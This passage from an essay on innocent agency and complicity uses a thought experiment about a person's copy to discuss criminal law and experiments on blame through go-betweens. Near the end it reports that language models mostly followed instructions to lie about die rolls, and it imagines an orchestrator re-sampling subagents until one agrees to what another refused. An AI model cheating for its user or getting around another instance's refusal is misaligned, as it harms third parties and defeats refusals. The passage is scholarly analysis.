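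It was still unclear what the volunteer had to be informed about. The Court of Appeal's *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026) concerned the death of Peter Farquhar, 69, probably from a combination of whisky and a prescribed sedative. Field had posed as his loving partner while defrauding him. The prosecution said that Field had given him the whisky in person, intending him to die. Farquhar knew that it was whisky and drank it willingly. The trial judge told the jury that giving him the whisky could still be a cause of death, unless Farquhar knew that Field meant it to kill him. The jury convicted Field of murder in 2019.

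In 2021 the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction, relying on an example from Field's own barrister. In his example, someone encourages a weak swimmer to enter the water, promising to help if there is trouble but secretly intending not to, and the swimmer drowns. The barrister had accepted that the person who made the promise could be guilty of homicide. The court thought Farquhar had been lured into danger in the same way when he drank with a man he believed cared for him.

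Five years later, a different bench of the Court of Appeal (2026) reached the opposite conclusion, holding that Field's secret intention did not change the act of drinking or make Farquhar's decision uninformed. For the whisky, Field's legal position was not materially different from Kennedy's. The court quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, and the Supreme Court agreed. LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial* quotes Lord Leggatt saying that only "believers in magical thinking" suppose that intentions cause physical events. Field's barrister pointed out that if a secret intention were enough, Field would have been a murderer had he handed Farquhar the car keys on request and Farquhar had then died in a crash.

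The whisky was equally dangerous whatever Field wanted, but the swimmer was wrong about the danger because no rescue was coming. The distinction is narrow, since Farquhar too may have assumed that his companion would call for help. It also doesn't settle how to treat the sedative. If somebody gave it to Farquhar without his knowledge, he made no informed choice to take it, and the case would be closer to the old poisonings.

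So Ada does not make the copy innocent by keeping her motive from it. A copy that knows whose archive it is, and that the rival wants it, knows enough not to be innocent, even if it doesn't know why Ada wants the archive erased. The false promise of a backup is different, because it leads the copy to think the erasure is less harmful than it is.

### Control instead of causation

German lawyers approach the problem differently. Claus Roxin argued in *Täterschaft und Tatherrschaft* (1963) that the principal is the central figure in the crime, the person who controls whether and how it happens. A person can control a crime by carrying it out, by sharing the work under a joint plan, or by controlling somebody else who carries it out. Roxin divided this last form into control through error, coercion and an organisation. He kept close to the familiar boundary for coercion, where a person who makes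 threats is a principal only if the law excuses the one who gives in, but he went beyond it for error and organisations.

The best-known case on error is the Sirius case, which Germany's Federal Court of Justice decided in 1983. A man persuaded a young woman that he came from the star Sirius and that his task was to help certain valuable people live on after their bodies were destroyed. He told her that a new body was waiting in a red room on Lake Geneva, and that she would wake up in that body as an artist once she left her old one. On his advice she insured her life and named him the beneficiary. Then she sat in a bath and dropped a running hairdryer into the water.

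The woman felt only a tingling. The man telephoned to check and was surprised when she answered. He spent about three hours on the phone giving her further instructions, then gave up because he thought it was hopeless. The court upheld his conviction for attempted murder through another person, with the woman as both victim and agent. She knew the hairdryer was supposed to destroy her body, but rejected the idea of suicide because she thought her life would continue. The court stressed that he had made her believe she would go on living on earth as a human being, not in an afterlife, and so had hidden from her that she was about to kill herself.

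A theory of innocent agency could also explain this result, since the woman was guilty of nothing. The Cat King case of 1988 is harder to explain that way. A woman and a man convinced a police officer who lived with them that an evil being called the Cat King threatened the world. The woman hated her former boyfriend's wife. The pair told the officer that the Cat King demanded the wife as a human sacrifice and would otherwise kill millions of people. The officer recognised that this would be murder and objected that the Bible forbade killing. They answered that the commandment didn't apply to a divine mission. He stabbed the wife from behind in her flower shop, but she survived.

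The officer was himself guilty of attempted murder. He knew that he was stabbing a human being, and his mistake in thinking it permissible counted as avoidable under German law. The Federal Court nevertheless held that the two people who had sent him were also principals. It based this on the kind of error, how far it went and how strongly they had influenced him, rather than solely on whether he was guilty. German lawyers call someone who acts through a guilty agent in this way "the perpetrator behind the perpetrator". In England the officer would be the principal and the other two accessories.

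### Control through an organisation

In Roxin's third form of control, a leader acts through an organisation without having to deceive or threaten its members. Roxin developed the idea with the Nazi state in mind, soon after the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps. The leader can be confident that someone will carry out an order, because if one guard refuses, another takes his place. The leader therefore controls the result, even though each guard acts freely and is fully guilty. Roxin also required the organisation to operate outside the law, as a criminal state or a mafia does.

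In 1994 the Federal Court applied the idea to three members of East Germany's National Defence Council, for killings at the border with West Germany. The trial court had treated two of them as instigators and one as a helper. The Federal Court held that all three were principals, even though the border guards were guilty too. It also suggested that the approach could apply to businesses. Roxin disagreed, because an employee who receives a criminal order from a company can normally refuse it with the law on their side.

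The International Criminal Court took up the theory in its case against Germain Katanga, a militia commander in the Democratic Republic of Congo, over an attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003. When the judges confirmed the charges in 2008, they relied on the Rome Statute's rule that a person can commit a crime through someone else even if that other person is also guilty. They required a hierarchical organisation whose members obeyed almost automatically. A leader could secure that obedience, for example, by having members who were replaceable or by putting recruits such as abducted children through violent training.

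In 2014 a majority of Katanga's trial judges accepted the theory of control through an organisation in principle, but found that the prosecution had not proved that he had this kind of control over his militia. They instead convicted him as an accessory, for contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose. The court later used the theory to convict Bosco Ntaganda, another Congolese commander, and Dominic Ongwen, a commander in the Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda. Its Appeals Chamber upheld Ntaganda's conviction in 2021 and Ongwen's in 2022.

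Several of the court's judges have criticised the theory. In Thomas Lubanga's case in 2012, Judge Adrian Fulford argued that it had no basis in the Statute and made judges speculate about what would have happened without the accused. He added that German law separates principals from accessories so carefully because it sets lower punishments for people who only help, which the Statute does not. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert objected, also in 2012, that the Statute mentions committing crimes through another person, not through an organisation. In her view, treating people as interchangeable parts of an apparatus overlooks the personal influence that one human being must have over another.

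### Ada's second and third versions

In version 2, where the copy knows everything, English law would make Ada an accessory, provided that she and the copy count as two people. On Roxin's theory, she doesn't control the copy through error or coercion, so she is an instigator, and German law punishes instigators like principals. If she did more, such as supplying the passwords under a plan she and the copy had made, she could be a joint principal. The lower range of punishment applies only to someone who helped, so it is unlikely to apply to Ada, since the idea was hers.

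Someone who is called an "accessory" to a copy's wrong may still be fully to blame for it. Blomberg (2023) argues for this in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* by comparing two cases. In the first, Stringer tells Omar the truth so that Omar will kill Mouzone. In the second, Stringer shoots at Mouzone himself, with the same 0.8 chance of success. In both cases, Stringer directly controls only a decision or a movement of his own body, but he intends and foresees the death, and his act brings it about as he intended. Blomberg concludes that Stringer is fully to blame in both. In the first case Omar is fully to blame too, and perhaps Stringer has done an extra wrong by turning him into a killer.

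Some philosophers set a stricter condition. Daniel Story, whom Blomberg mentions, argues that one person can be responsible for another's act if the other acts directly on the first person's intention and that intention continues to regulate what the other does. A copy made after Ada has decided to destroy the archive meets only part of this condition. It starts with her intention, but after the split either of them can have second thoughts without the other noticing. On Blomberg's account this doesn't matter, because Ada is fully to blame for the result she set out to produce whether or not the copy shares her intention. The copy is also to blame for going along with it.

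In version 3, Ada lies and the copy suspects that she is lying. Since recklessness is enough for this crime, the copy can be guilty without being certain. On the strict common-law rule, it is then not an innocent agent, and Ada is an accessory. There is a good argument that she is also a principal, because she lied about the archive itself and not just about her motives, so under *Kennedy* the copy's decision was not fully informed. The Cat King case supports the same conclusion, though less clearly, because Ada's single lie was much weaker than the long manipulation of the police officer.

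Because the copy resembles Ada, it will often have a harder time than a stranger claiming that it noticed nothing. A stranger might have no reason to doubt her story, but the copy remembers her quarrel with the rival and knows how she talks when she wants something.

### Are copies replaceable?

Copies are as interchangeable as agents can be, and Ada can make another whenever she needs one. They therefore seem to be ideal members of the kind of organisation Roxin describes. If being replaceable were enough to make Ada a principal, she would be one even in version 2.

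But one mind with one willing copy is not an apparatus of power. The copy erases the archive because it shares Ada's grudge, and no one would pressure it if it refused. Making many copies would not create such an apparatus unless Ada also had some authority over them.

The likeness of the copies also makes it less useful to replace one that refuses. Replacing a guard who refuses works because people differ, and the next one may have fewer scruples. If Ada's copy refuses because the plan is wrong or too risky, a second copy with the same character and information will probably refuse for the same reason. To get a different answer, she would have to tell it something different, and if what she tells it is false, she is back to control through error. If she is confident that every copy will agree, her confidence is a prediction and does not give her control over them.

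Subagents fit the model somewhat better than Ada's copies do. An orchestrator gives the instructions, and a subagent's training already inclines it to follow them, which recalls the International Criminal Court's point about training. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a second instance with identical instructions may agree to something the first refused. An orchestrator that kept trying until one instance complied would be treating subagents as replaceable, like the guard Roxin described. But the developer, not the orchestrator, did the training, and an orchestrator inside an ordinary company does not belong to an organisation outside the law.

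### Finding out midway

The copy may start out innocent and learn the truth partway through. Say it has erased four of the archive's ten volumes when it opens a message showing that the rival still uses them.

- **If the copy stops,** it has committed no crime. Ada is guilty as a principal of destroying four volumes, and in most legal systems she would also be guilty of attempting to destroy the rest.
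- **If it carries on,** it becomes guilty as a principal for the other six, since it now knows what it is doing. Ada becomes an accessory for those six. Glanville Williams, whom Alldridge quotes, says that a sender who has done everything they meant to do causes the result only if there was "no subsequent criminal volition of another".
- **If the deletion is running by itself,** and the copy could cancel it but doesn't, the copy may be guilty for doing nothing. In *Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and went to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because he had a duty to act once he realised that he had started the fire.

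The last case is probably the worst for Ada. Courts are less willing to find that a causal chain was broken by a failure to intervene than by a new act, so she could remain the principal for all ten volumes, with the copy also guilty. Her legal role could depend on whether the software requires the copy to confirm each volume or only the first.

The copy might also have a good reason to continue, for example if a half-erased archive would corrupt a hospital's records and only finishing the erasure could prevent that. Under Kadish's rule, as Alldridge reads it, the copy's informed choice would still break the causal link between Ada and the result. Alldridge suggests that the rule should perhaps apply only where the later act is itself a crime. On that view, if the copy continued for a lawful reason, Ada would count as the one who destroyed the whole archive.

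## Are there wrongs that cannot be committed through another?

So far Ada's crime has been the destruction of an archive, which she can commit by any means. Other crimes consist of a particular act, such as entering a building or escaping from prison, and it sounds strange to say that someone did one of these through another person. Lanham discusses *People v. Unger* (1977), in which an American court remarked that if threats force a prisoner to escape, the person who made the threats is guilty of the crime. Lanham agrees that this person is guilty, but finds it unconvincing to say that they escaped from jail through an innocent agent, since they may not have gone anywhere.

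### Results and acts

Alldridge argues that courts hardly need the doctrine of innocent agency for result crimes. If one man pushes another in front of a car and the driver can't avoid hitting him, the man who pushed has killed him, and the court doesn't have to treat the driving as his act. The same is true of the early poisoners, because what the go-betweens did was a consequence of what the poisoners had done. In a conduct crime, however, the agent performs the criminal act itself. The sender can be the principal only if the law treats that act as the sender's own, and Alldridge thinks this is often a fiction.

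The legal philosopher Michael Moore points out in *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability* that conduct crimes have results too. A burglar causes an entry, a thief causes the stolen thing to move, and a drunk driver causes a car to be in motion. Lawyers tend to miss this because so little comes between the offender's bodily movement and the result.

Moore's point may explain why writers sort the same crimes differently. Lanham lists theft and burglary, along with murder, as easy to commit through an agent, while Alldridge thinks theft and burglary fit the doctrine badly. But the meaning of some verbs also determines whose body has to be involved. Peter's drone can take a wallet for him because taking depends on what happens to the wallet, whereas entering depends on where the person who enters ends up.

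In *Pratt v. Martin* (1911), which Alldridge describes, an English court held that a man who had sent his dog onto someone else's land had not entered it himself for the purposes of the Game Act 1831. One of the judges thought it enough to say that the man "did not enter or be upon the land". Alldridge thinks this was obviously true, and that it supports the view that someone who sends a child, a trained monkey or a robot into a house has not entered it and so is not a burglar. The two leading textbooks on theft disagreed with him.

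Being physically there may not be enough either. Lanham describes *R. v. Rasool* (1924), in which a South African court acquitted a man charged with helping a prohibited person to enter the province of Natal. He had taken his three-year-old child there. One judge in the majority said that entering required a conscious act, and compared the child to a dummy. Two judges dissented, reasoning that the statute required only a prohibited immigrant and someone who helped.

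### Crimes that only certain people can commit

Alldridge identifies two kinds of conduct crime that cause particular trouble. Only a certain class of people, such as officials, licence holders or owners, can commit the first kind. The second kind is defined so that the offender must perform the act in person. Kadish calls the second kind "nonproxyable".

The fraudulent sale in *State v. Hunkins* belongs to the first kind. The Wisconsin statute punished anyone who "shall convey real estate" with intent to defraud, knowing of a mortgage or similar claim on it. The defendant had planned the fraud, but the land belonged to Aurelia Hunkins, who signed the deed unaware of the fraud. Justice Winslow wrote for the court that the defendant had conveyed the land "in a legal sense" although someone else had signed.

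Justice Pinney dissented. He called the fraud "most reprehensible" but said that only a person with title can convey land, and the defendant had none. He accepted that a person can commit a crime through an innocent agent, but only if that person has the legal capacity to commit it. The legislature had left a gap in the law, which he thought only it could fill.

American federal courts had a similar argument about doctors who wrote bogus prescriptions for addicts. The crime was selling drugs, but the pharmacist did the selling. In *Jackson v. U.S.* (1924), an appeals court held that a doctor was not guilty of selling if the pharmacist didn't know that the prescription was improper. In *Nigro v. U.S.* (1941), the same court changed its mind in the case of a doctor who had written 500 morphine prescriptions for one addict over two years. As Lanham recounts, one judge observed that under the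 earlier rule a doctor's guilt would depend on the addict's whim, since the doctor would be guilty only if the addict chose a dishonest pharmacist.

This is a good argument against letting the go-between's innocence protect the sender, and it applies beyond medicine. Congress later adopted the rule on "willfully causing" a crime, which covers defendants who work through guilty or innocent intermediaries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Aiding, Abetting, and the Like* (2014). Under this rule, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of two civilians for conspiring to violate a man's rights "under colour of law", meaning with official authority. Neither civilian had such authority, and a jury had acquitted the police officers who did.

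### Cogan and Leak

*Regina v Cogan and Another* (1975), usually called *Cogan and Leak*, has divided writers more than any other case. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife. Leak knew that she did not consent, but Cogan believed that she did. The House of Lords had decided a few weeks earlier that a man who honestly believed the woman consented was not guilty of rape, however unreasonable his belief. The Court of Appeal therefore quashed Cogan's conviction.

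Prosecutors had charged Leak as an accessory. Under English law at the time, a husband living with his wife could not commit rape by having sex with her against her will. English law has since abolished that immunity, and it now requires a belief in consent to be reasonable. The court upheld Leak's conviction because his wife had been raped and he had procured the rape, even though the man who did it was not guilty. It added that prosecutors could have charged Leak as a principal, because the legal presumption that a wife consented to sex with her husband did not extend to a friend he had sent.

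Alldridge wants Leak convicted but objects to calling him a principal. The charge would have to say that Leak had sex with his wife without her consent. That isn't what happened, and in 1975 it would not have been a crime if it had. A husband's immunity from a rape charge has since been abolished, but the charge would still be false because Leak did not perform the act.

The Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency* says the Australian Code implicitly rejects the decision in *R v Cogan*, because what Cogan did would not have been rape if Leak had done it. The case had more success in England. In *Howe*, one of the Law Lords called it "horrible" but thought it settled whether someone who procures a killing can be guilty when the killer is acquitted, according to extracts in vLex's *R v Cogan* (1975).

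### Principal, accessory or neither?

In 1980, Lanham listed three academic opinions on cases like Leak's. Some writers thought Leak had committed rape through an innocent agent, and others thought he had helped with the physical part of the crime. Glanville Williams thought neither theory worked and that Leak should, regrettably, have been acquitted. Lanham added a fourth view, that Leak was guilty as a principal because he caused the prohibited act.

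Under Alldridge's proposal about accessories, Leak was an accessory because Cogan's act was wrongful. Sex without the woman's consent is wrong even if the man mistakenly believes she consents, as shown by her right to use force against him. Cogan's mistake gave him a personal excuse, but it didn't make the act permissible. Kadish rejected this reasoning, arguing that if Cogan committed no crime, then English criminal law had not prohibited what Cogan did.

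Alldridge has the stronger argument. A court may acquit someone because it would be unfair to blame them, and an acquittal for that reason doesn't give anyone permission to do the same thing. But his approach also has gaps, because it requires a wrongful act by the agent, and some crimes involve acts that are wrongful only when done with a particular state of mind. Kemp did nothing wrong by conducting a sham wedding that he thought was a charade, and Alldridge accepts that the groom was probably not guilty either.

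The same problem arises when the agent is justified. If a man who hates his neighbour falsely reports a gas leak, firefighters may lawfully break into the neighbour's house. Their entry is not wrongful, so he can't be an accessory to it. Alldridge would convict someone who caused a death through another person's lawful act, but he admits that the usual verbs for conduct crimes can't be read that broadly.

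His larger objection rests on the principle of legality, under which courts may punish people only for what the law already forbids. He thinks courts violate it when they punish defendants for one thing because they did something else that was equally bad. Justice Pinney makes the same argument, and it is strong when applied to judges. If they could extend a statute to any conduct as bad as what it describes, the legislature would no longer decide what is criminal. It doesn't matter much that Leak and the fraudulent seller knew they were doing wrong.

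Against legislatures, the argument has almost no force. Alldridge himself concedes that it fails once a statute expressly covers people who cause others to perform prohibited acts. There are several ways to write such a statute:

- **Redefine the crime.** If rape is defined as causing someone to be penetrated without consent, the Attorney-General's Department notes, prosecutors no longer need the doctrine of innocent agency.
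- **Add a general rule.** A draft code that the Law Commission produced in 1989, but Parliament never enacted, would have made the sender a principal even where the definition implied that the offender must act personally. The Commission admitted that the label was odd but called this a matter of "nomenclature and not of substance".
- **Create a separate form of guilt.** A Canadian proposal would have made it a crime to "use" another person to commit a crime, without claiming that the user had performed the act.

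Alldridge prefers the Canadian version to the English one because it describes the sender accurately. He also objects on practical grounds that, under the English draft, a jury might have to decide whether Cogan was guilty before anyone knew whether Leak was a principal or an accessory, although Leak had done the same thing in either case.

Williams defended the doctrine of innocent agency against Alldridge, but he accepted that courts may use it only where they can regard the agent's act as the instigator's. This fits his earlier opinion that Leak should have been acquitted. He also thought that ordinary rules of causation could make up for the doctrine's limits. They can for crimes defined by their results, but causing an act doesn't count as performing it unless the law says that causing it is enough.

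Kadish, by contrast, calls the limits "wholly technical" in a passage that Alldridge quotes. He says they come from how crimes are defined, not from morality or policy. He argues that if it is fair to convict someone for helping a guilty person commit a nonproxyable crime, it is equally fair to convict someone for causing an unwitting person to do the same thing.

This is convincing for Leak and the fraudulent seller. Leak's wife suffered the same wrong whether or not Cogan knew that she didn't consent. But some limits on who can commit a crime have a purpose. English law does not allow a person to be convicted as an accessory to a crime that exists to protect people like them, and Alldridge shows that the 1989 draft could have made such a person a principal instead. The Model Penal Code avoids this by letting a person who cannot commit a crime themselves be guilty of it through another,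 unless that would defeat the purpose of the limit.

Other rules restrict one person in particular. Suppose a court bans a man from driving and he hires a chauffeur. Nobody would accuse him of driving while banned, because the court wanted him to stop driving and he has. Yet the Australian section, read literally, covers him, because he has procured conduct that would have been an offence if he had engaged in it himself. A court would surely find a way to avoid that result. Kadish's argument doesn't apply to him, since it assumes that the go-between does something the law prohibits, and the chauffeur's driving is legal.

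### Where Ada may not go

No court has decided a case about a copy, and none of these writers discusses copies. Their arguments therefore apply to Ada only by analogy, and the conclusions have no legal authority.

Suppose a court order forbids Ada to enter her rival's museum, which is open to the public. She sends a copy of herself, with its own body, to look around. The copy doesn't know about the order.

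If the copy is legally the same person as Ada, the personal-act limit no longer applies, because Ada herself has entered the museum. The same would be true of crimes that only certain people can commit. If Ada were a public official, her copy would be one too. The court would still have to accept that one defendant can know about an order in one place while unknowingly breaking it in another, which has no close parallel among human beings.

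If the copy is another person, the limit still applies, because the copy has entered the museum and Ada has not. Ada can't be an accessory either, even on Alldridge's generous theory, because the order doesn't bind the copy and the copy has done nothing wrong by visiting a public museum. If the museum were closed and the copy broke in, the copy's entry would be wrongful in itself, and Ada could be guilty in one of the ways that Alldridge, Kadish and Lanham propose.

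The copy might also count as a thing. That made no difference in the archive case, but it helps Ada here, because the man in *Pratt v. Martin* was held not to have entered the land when his dog did.

A court could prevent all this by drafting the order carefully. Alldridge mentions an English licensing law that forbids people to do certain things "either himself or by his servant or agent". An order could name copies in the same way, and a court would often have good reason to do so. If the order is meant to protect the rival from Ada's grudge, a copy with the same grudge is nearly as unwelcome as Ada, while a stranger sent to buy a postcard is not.

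### Promises about oneself

Ada has promised her sister not to read her diary. She asks a copy of herself to read it and tell her what it says.

If the copy is the same person as Ada, she has broken her promise not to read her sister's diary, and if it is another person, she can truthfully say that she never read it. But she could say the same if she had sent a stranger, and her sister would still object, because she wanted to keep the diary private from Ada. The legality principle doesn't help Ada, because it makes courts read criminal statutes narrowly on the grounds that the state is about to punish someone, whereas a promise covers what the two people understood by it. A copy that remembers making the promise may also think that it is bound, and then it would not be an innocent agent if it read the diary.

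Some promises are only about oneself. If Ada has injured her back and promises her doctor not to lift anything heavy, she can send a copy with a healthy back to carry her boxes. Even if the law treated them as one person, the doctor would have no reason to complain.

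## Do people assign less blame when a wrong is done through someone else?

In version 1, the law treats Ada as if she had erased the archive herself. Ordinary people may blame her less. In most experiments by psychologists and economists, people judge someone who does harm through a go-between more leniently than someone who does it directly. But few of the go-betweens in these experiments resemble Ada's deceived copy.

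### One case at a time, or side by side

In 2005 the drug company Merck sold two slow-selling cancer drugs to a smaller firm, Ovation, which raised the price. Some patients' monthly costs rose from $160 to $1,100, while Merck kept manufacturing the drugs. Paharia, Kassam and colleagues based several experiments on this case in *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (2009).

In the first study, the researchers recruited 150 people online. Some read about a company that raised the price of a cancer drug from $3 a pill to $9. Others read that the company sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then raised the price to $15. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 meant "very unethical", the company scored 6.85 on average for raising the price itself and 5.05 for selling the rights, even though patients ended up paying more after the sale.

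A third group read both versions and was asked which was worse. They leaned the other way, rating selling as worse by an average of 0.94 on a scale from -5 to 5. The same reversal appeared when the researchers asked 165 people about a developer building on toxic land and 69 people about a polluting power plant.

The indirect version always did more harm, so these reversals don't show that people ignore indirectness when they compare cases. The researchers therefore ran the drug story again with a final price of $9 in every version. They asked 518 Kentucky residents to judge one version each, and 43 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to judge all four.

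| What the company did | Score when seen alone | Score when seen side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Raised the price itself | 7.45 | 5.92 |
| Sold the drug to a firm that raised the price | 5.85 | 4.56 |
| Sold the drug, knowing that the firm would raise the price | 6.35 | 5.77 |
| Paid the firm to sell the drug at the higher price | 6.62 | 5.76 |

The two columns come from different groups of people, so the useful comparisons are within each column. People who read only one version judged the company most harshly when it raised the price itself. They were more lenient even when it had fixed the price by contract and the other firm only sold the pills. People who saw all four versions were more lenient only about the second version, which leaves open whether the company knew what would happen, and not knowing is a good reason to blame someone less. This group was small, but its scores for the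 other three versions were almost identical.

Another experiment, with 142 people, suggests that the leniency arises partly because people don't ask why anyone would want a go-between. Participants gave the company 5.42 if they read before rating it that it might have sold the drug to avoid bad publicity, and 4.40 if they read this only afterwards. The company scored 6.36 when it raised the price itself.

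### A go-between who is free to refuse

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, measured blame by letting people take money from each other. They put students in Zurich into groups of four to share 20 points, each worth about $2.40. The first player could choose a fair split, with 5 points each, or an unfair one that gave 9 points each to the first and second players and 1 point each to the other two, the "receivers". The first player could also make the second player choose instead. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the other players.

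In the main version, with 144 participants, receivers took an average of 4.27 points from a first player who chose the unfair split directly. When the first player delegated the decision and the second chose the unfair split, receivers took an average of only 1.31 points from the first player and 3.96 from the second. The pattern was much the same when other participants played ten rounds with changing partners, and receivers did not become harsher towards first players who delegated.

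There are two reasons not to apply these numbers directly to Ada. First, players who passed on the decision didn't know what the second player would choose, and might have hoped for the fair split. In the main version, 12 of the 20 second players who were given the decision chose it. Ada, however, sends the copy in order to destroy the archive. Second, the receiver could take away at most seven points in total, and so couldn't take seven from each of the two players. The design itself therefore made blame somewhat like a fixed sum to divide.

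Bartling and Fischbacher suggest a simple measure of responsibility that accounts for the results better than the other motives they considered. It looks at how much each player's move raised the probability of the unfair split. At the rates in the main version, that probability was about 39% before anyone moved:

- 17% of first players chose the unfair split themselves.
- 56% delegated, and 40% of the second players they delegated to chose the unfair split, which adds another 22%.

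Delegating raised the probability from 39% to 40%, and the second player's choice then raised it to 100%. On this measure, the second player was responsible for almost all of the increase.

The measure gives a very different result for Ada. Suppose the archive is unlikely to be destroyed until she sends a copy that will almost certainly erase it. Nearly all of the increase in risk then comes from her, whether the copy is deceived or knows everything and can be relied on to agree. Kadish's rule would treat the informed copy's choice as its own, however predictable it was. If people assign blame as the measure predicts, they may blame Ada more for using a reliable copy than for asking a stranger who might refuse.

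### A go-between with no choice

Like the copy in version 2, the second player in the Zurich game knew what was at stake and could have chosen the fair split. Other experiments come closer to innocent agency by giving the go-between no real choice.

In another version of the Zurich game, with 132 participants, the first player could delegate only to a die, which everyone knew had a 40% chance of producing the unfair split. When it did, receivers took 2.98 points from the first player, compared with 4.64 from one who chose the unfair split directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced the first player's punishment by just over a third, whereas delegating to a person, who could also be blamed, reduced it by just over two thirds.

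The reduction in blame didn't disappear completely, though the measure of responsibility predicts that it should, because the measure assigns no responsibility to chance. Perhaps receivers gave the first player some credit for leaving a 60% chance of a fair result. That would be reasonable, but it wouldn't reduce Ada's blame.

Bartling and Fischbacher also describe a 2011 experiment by the economist Coffman. One player could share $10 with a recipient, or take some or all of that sum from an intermediary, who would then have less to share. If the player took the full $10, the intermediary had nothing to give and could not have prevented the result. An observer who had seen everything could punish only the first player, and punished that player less for taking the full $10 from the intermediary than for keeping $10 instead of sharing it. Because the observer could not punish the intermediary,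 saving punishment for the intermediary can't explain the leniency. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?*, an article about blame and control, cites a similar finding for agents who could not choose a fair outcome.

The go-between can also be a machine. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick asked people about identical harms caused by human drivers or self-driving cars, and by human soldiers or robot soldiers. People blamed drivers and soldiers who did the task themselves more than those who had left it to a machine. But when the user was less involved, or didn't know about the programming that led to the harm, people shifted the blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

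An unaware user of this kind is probably closer to an innocent agent than anyone in the money games. The user starts the machine without knowing the crucial fact, and people look for someone earlier in the chain who does know it. This is consistent with the law, although being responsible for faulty programming is different from deliberately using the driver to hurt someone.

None of these experiments tests a case like *Michael*, in which one person deliberately deceives another into doing harm. The firm that sold the pills under contract knew the price, the intermediary in Coffman's game could see that no money was left, and a die can't be deceived. So people might still judge Ada in version 1 as harshly as the law does, or more harshly, because she also lied to the copy.

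### Is the leniency a mistake?

These experiments show how people assign blame, but not whether their judgments are right. Even if most people thought a poisoner less guilty for using a nurse, the poisoner might still deserve just as much blame.

Paharia and colleagues argue that the leniency is a bias, since it disappeared when people compared the versions and could see that the company knew what would happen. They concede that comparing cases isn't always the better way to judge, since it can draw attention to whatever is easiest to compare. Someone who reads four nearly identical stories may also guess what the experiment is about and try to be consistent.

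Even so, the comparison makes people consider whether the go-between is a good reason to excuse the company, and few seem to think so. Paharia and colleagues point out that hardly anyone would openly defend the view that a mobster is less culpable for using a hit man. They also suggest that people may think of responsibility as a fixed amount, so that blaming one person more means blaming another less. This is a mistake on Blomberg's account, which would hold both Stringer and Omar fully to blame for one killing. The mistake would be even stranger if the go-between were innocent, because then the go-between would have no share of the blame.

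Another possible explanation is that a go-between makes the wrongdoer's causal connection to the harm seem weaker. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, found that people judge whether an act is wrong mainly by the person's state of mind, but that blame and punishment also depend on the person's causal connection to the harm. This explanation fits the Zurich game, where receivers handed out punishments, better than the drug story, where participants rated how unethical the company had been. If it is correct, people are treating a longer chain of events as a weaker one, which the law does not do.

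Paharia and colleagues suspect that juries may be less willing to convict people who cause harm through others, even though the law is no more lenient towards them. This is possible, but their participants read a paragraph about a company and gave it a score. Jurors hear days of evidence, and a competent prosecutor will tell them why the defendant wanted a go-between. That kind of information reduced the leniency in the experiment about motive.

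### Why people delegate dirty work

The experiments give better evidence about why someone might want to act through another person. In the Zurich game, 17% of first players delegated when receivers could not punish anyone, and 56% did when receivers could. First players who delegated also ended with the most points, an average of 5.93, compared with 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one.

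Fear of punishment isn't the only reason people do wrong through someone else. In a variant of his obedience experiments, the psychologist Stanley Milgram let participants direct someone else to give the victim electric shocks. Paharia and colleagues report that participants were even more willing to continue when they didn't have to give the shocks themselves.

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, often almost nothing. People tended to hire the agents who would give the least, so they could benefit from a selfish decision without making it.

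The effect may depend on who chooses to delegate. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator*, Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal (2020) let people choose whether to decide how much to give a recipient or leave the decision to an agent. Those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Evidently, some selfish people don't mind being seen to act selfishly, so they don't need an agent to do it for them.

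Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied people who delegated to machines. Participants privately rolled a die ten times and earned one to six cents per roll, depending on the number reported, so they could cheat by reporting higher numbers. In one experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine that reported for them. A second experiment, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results.

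| How participants reported their rolls | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying which number to report for each roll | about 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

The less precisely people had to say what they wanted, the more they cheated. Someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to type "report a six when I roll a two". The researchers argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can avoid stating the dishonest part. This resembles wilful blindness, except that the participants avoided saying something rather than learning it. Those who chose the machine's training examples could probably tell what it would do, since a separate group mostly predicted its behaviour correctly from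 each set.

The figure for the dial partly reflects how the researchers scored it, because only one of the seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest. A person who set the dial at random would have had a one in seven chance of being classed as honest. The result for the rule is more convincing. The rule left the machine no discretion, and people had to spell out every lie, yet they still cheated more than those who reported the numbers themselves, which the researchers had not expected.

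In another of their studies, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. They didn't ask machines to cheat noticeably more often than they asked humans. But when the instructions called for full cheating, about half of the human agents refused, even though obeying would have earned them money, while the machines overwhelmingly complied. Explicitly forbidding cheating in this task reduced the machines' compliance with such requests but usually didn't eliminate it. The machines were language models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

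Delegating to a machine can also make people behave better. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports this effect in a game where a group must contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Instructing an agent in that game commits a person to a plan for the common good, whereas delegating in the die game offered only a way to cheat.

### Blame for a duplicate

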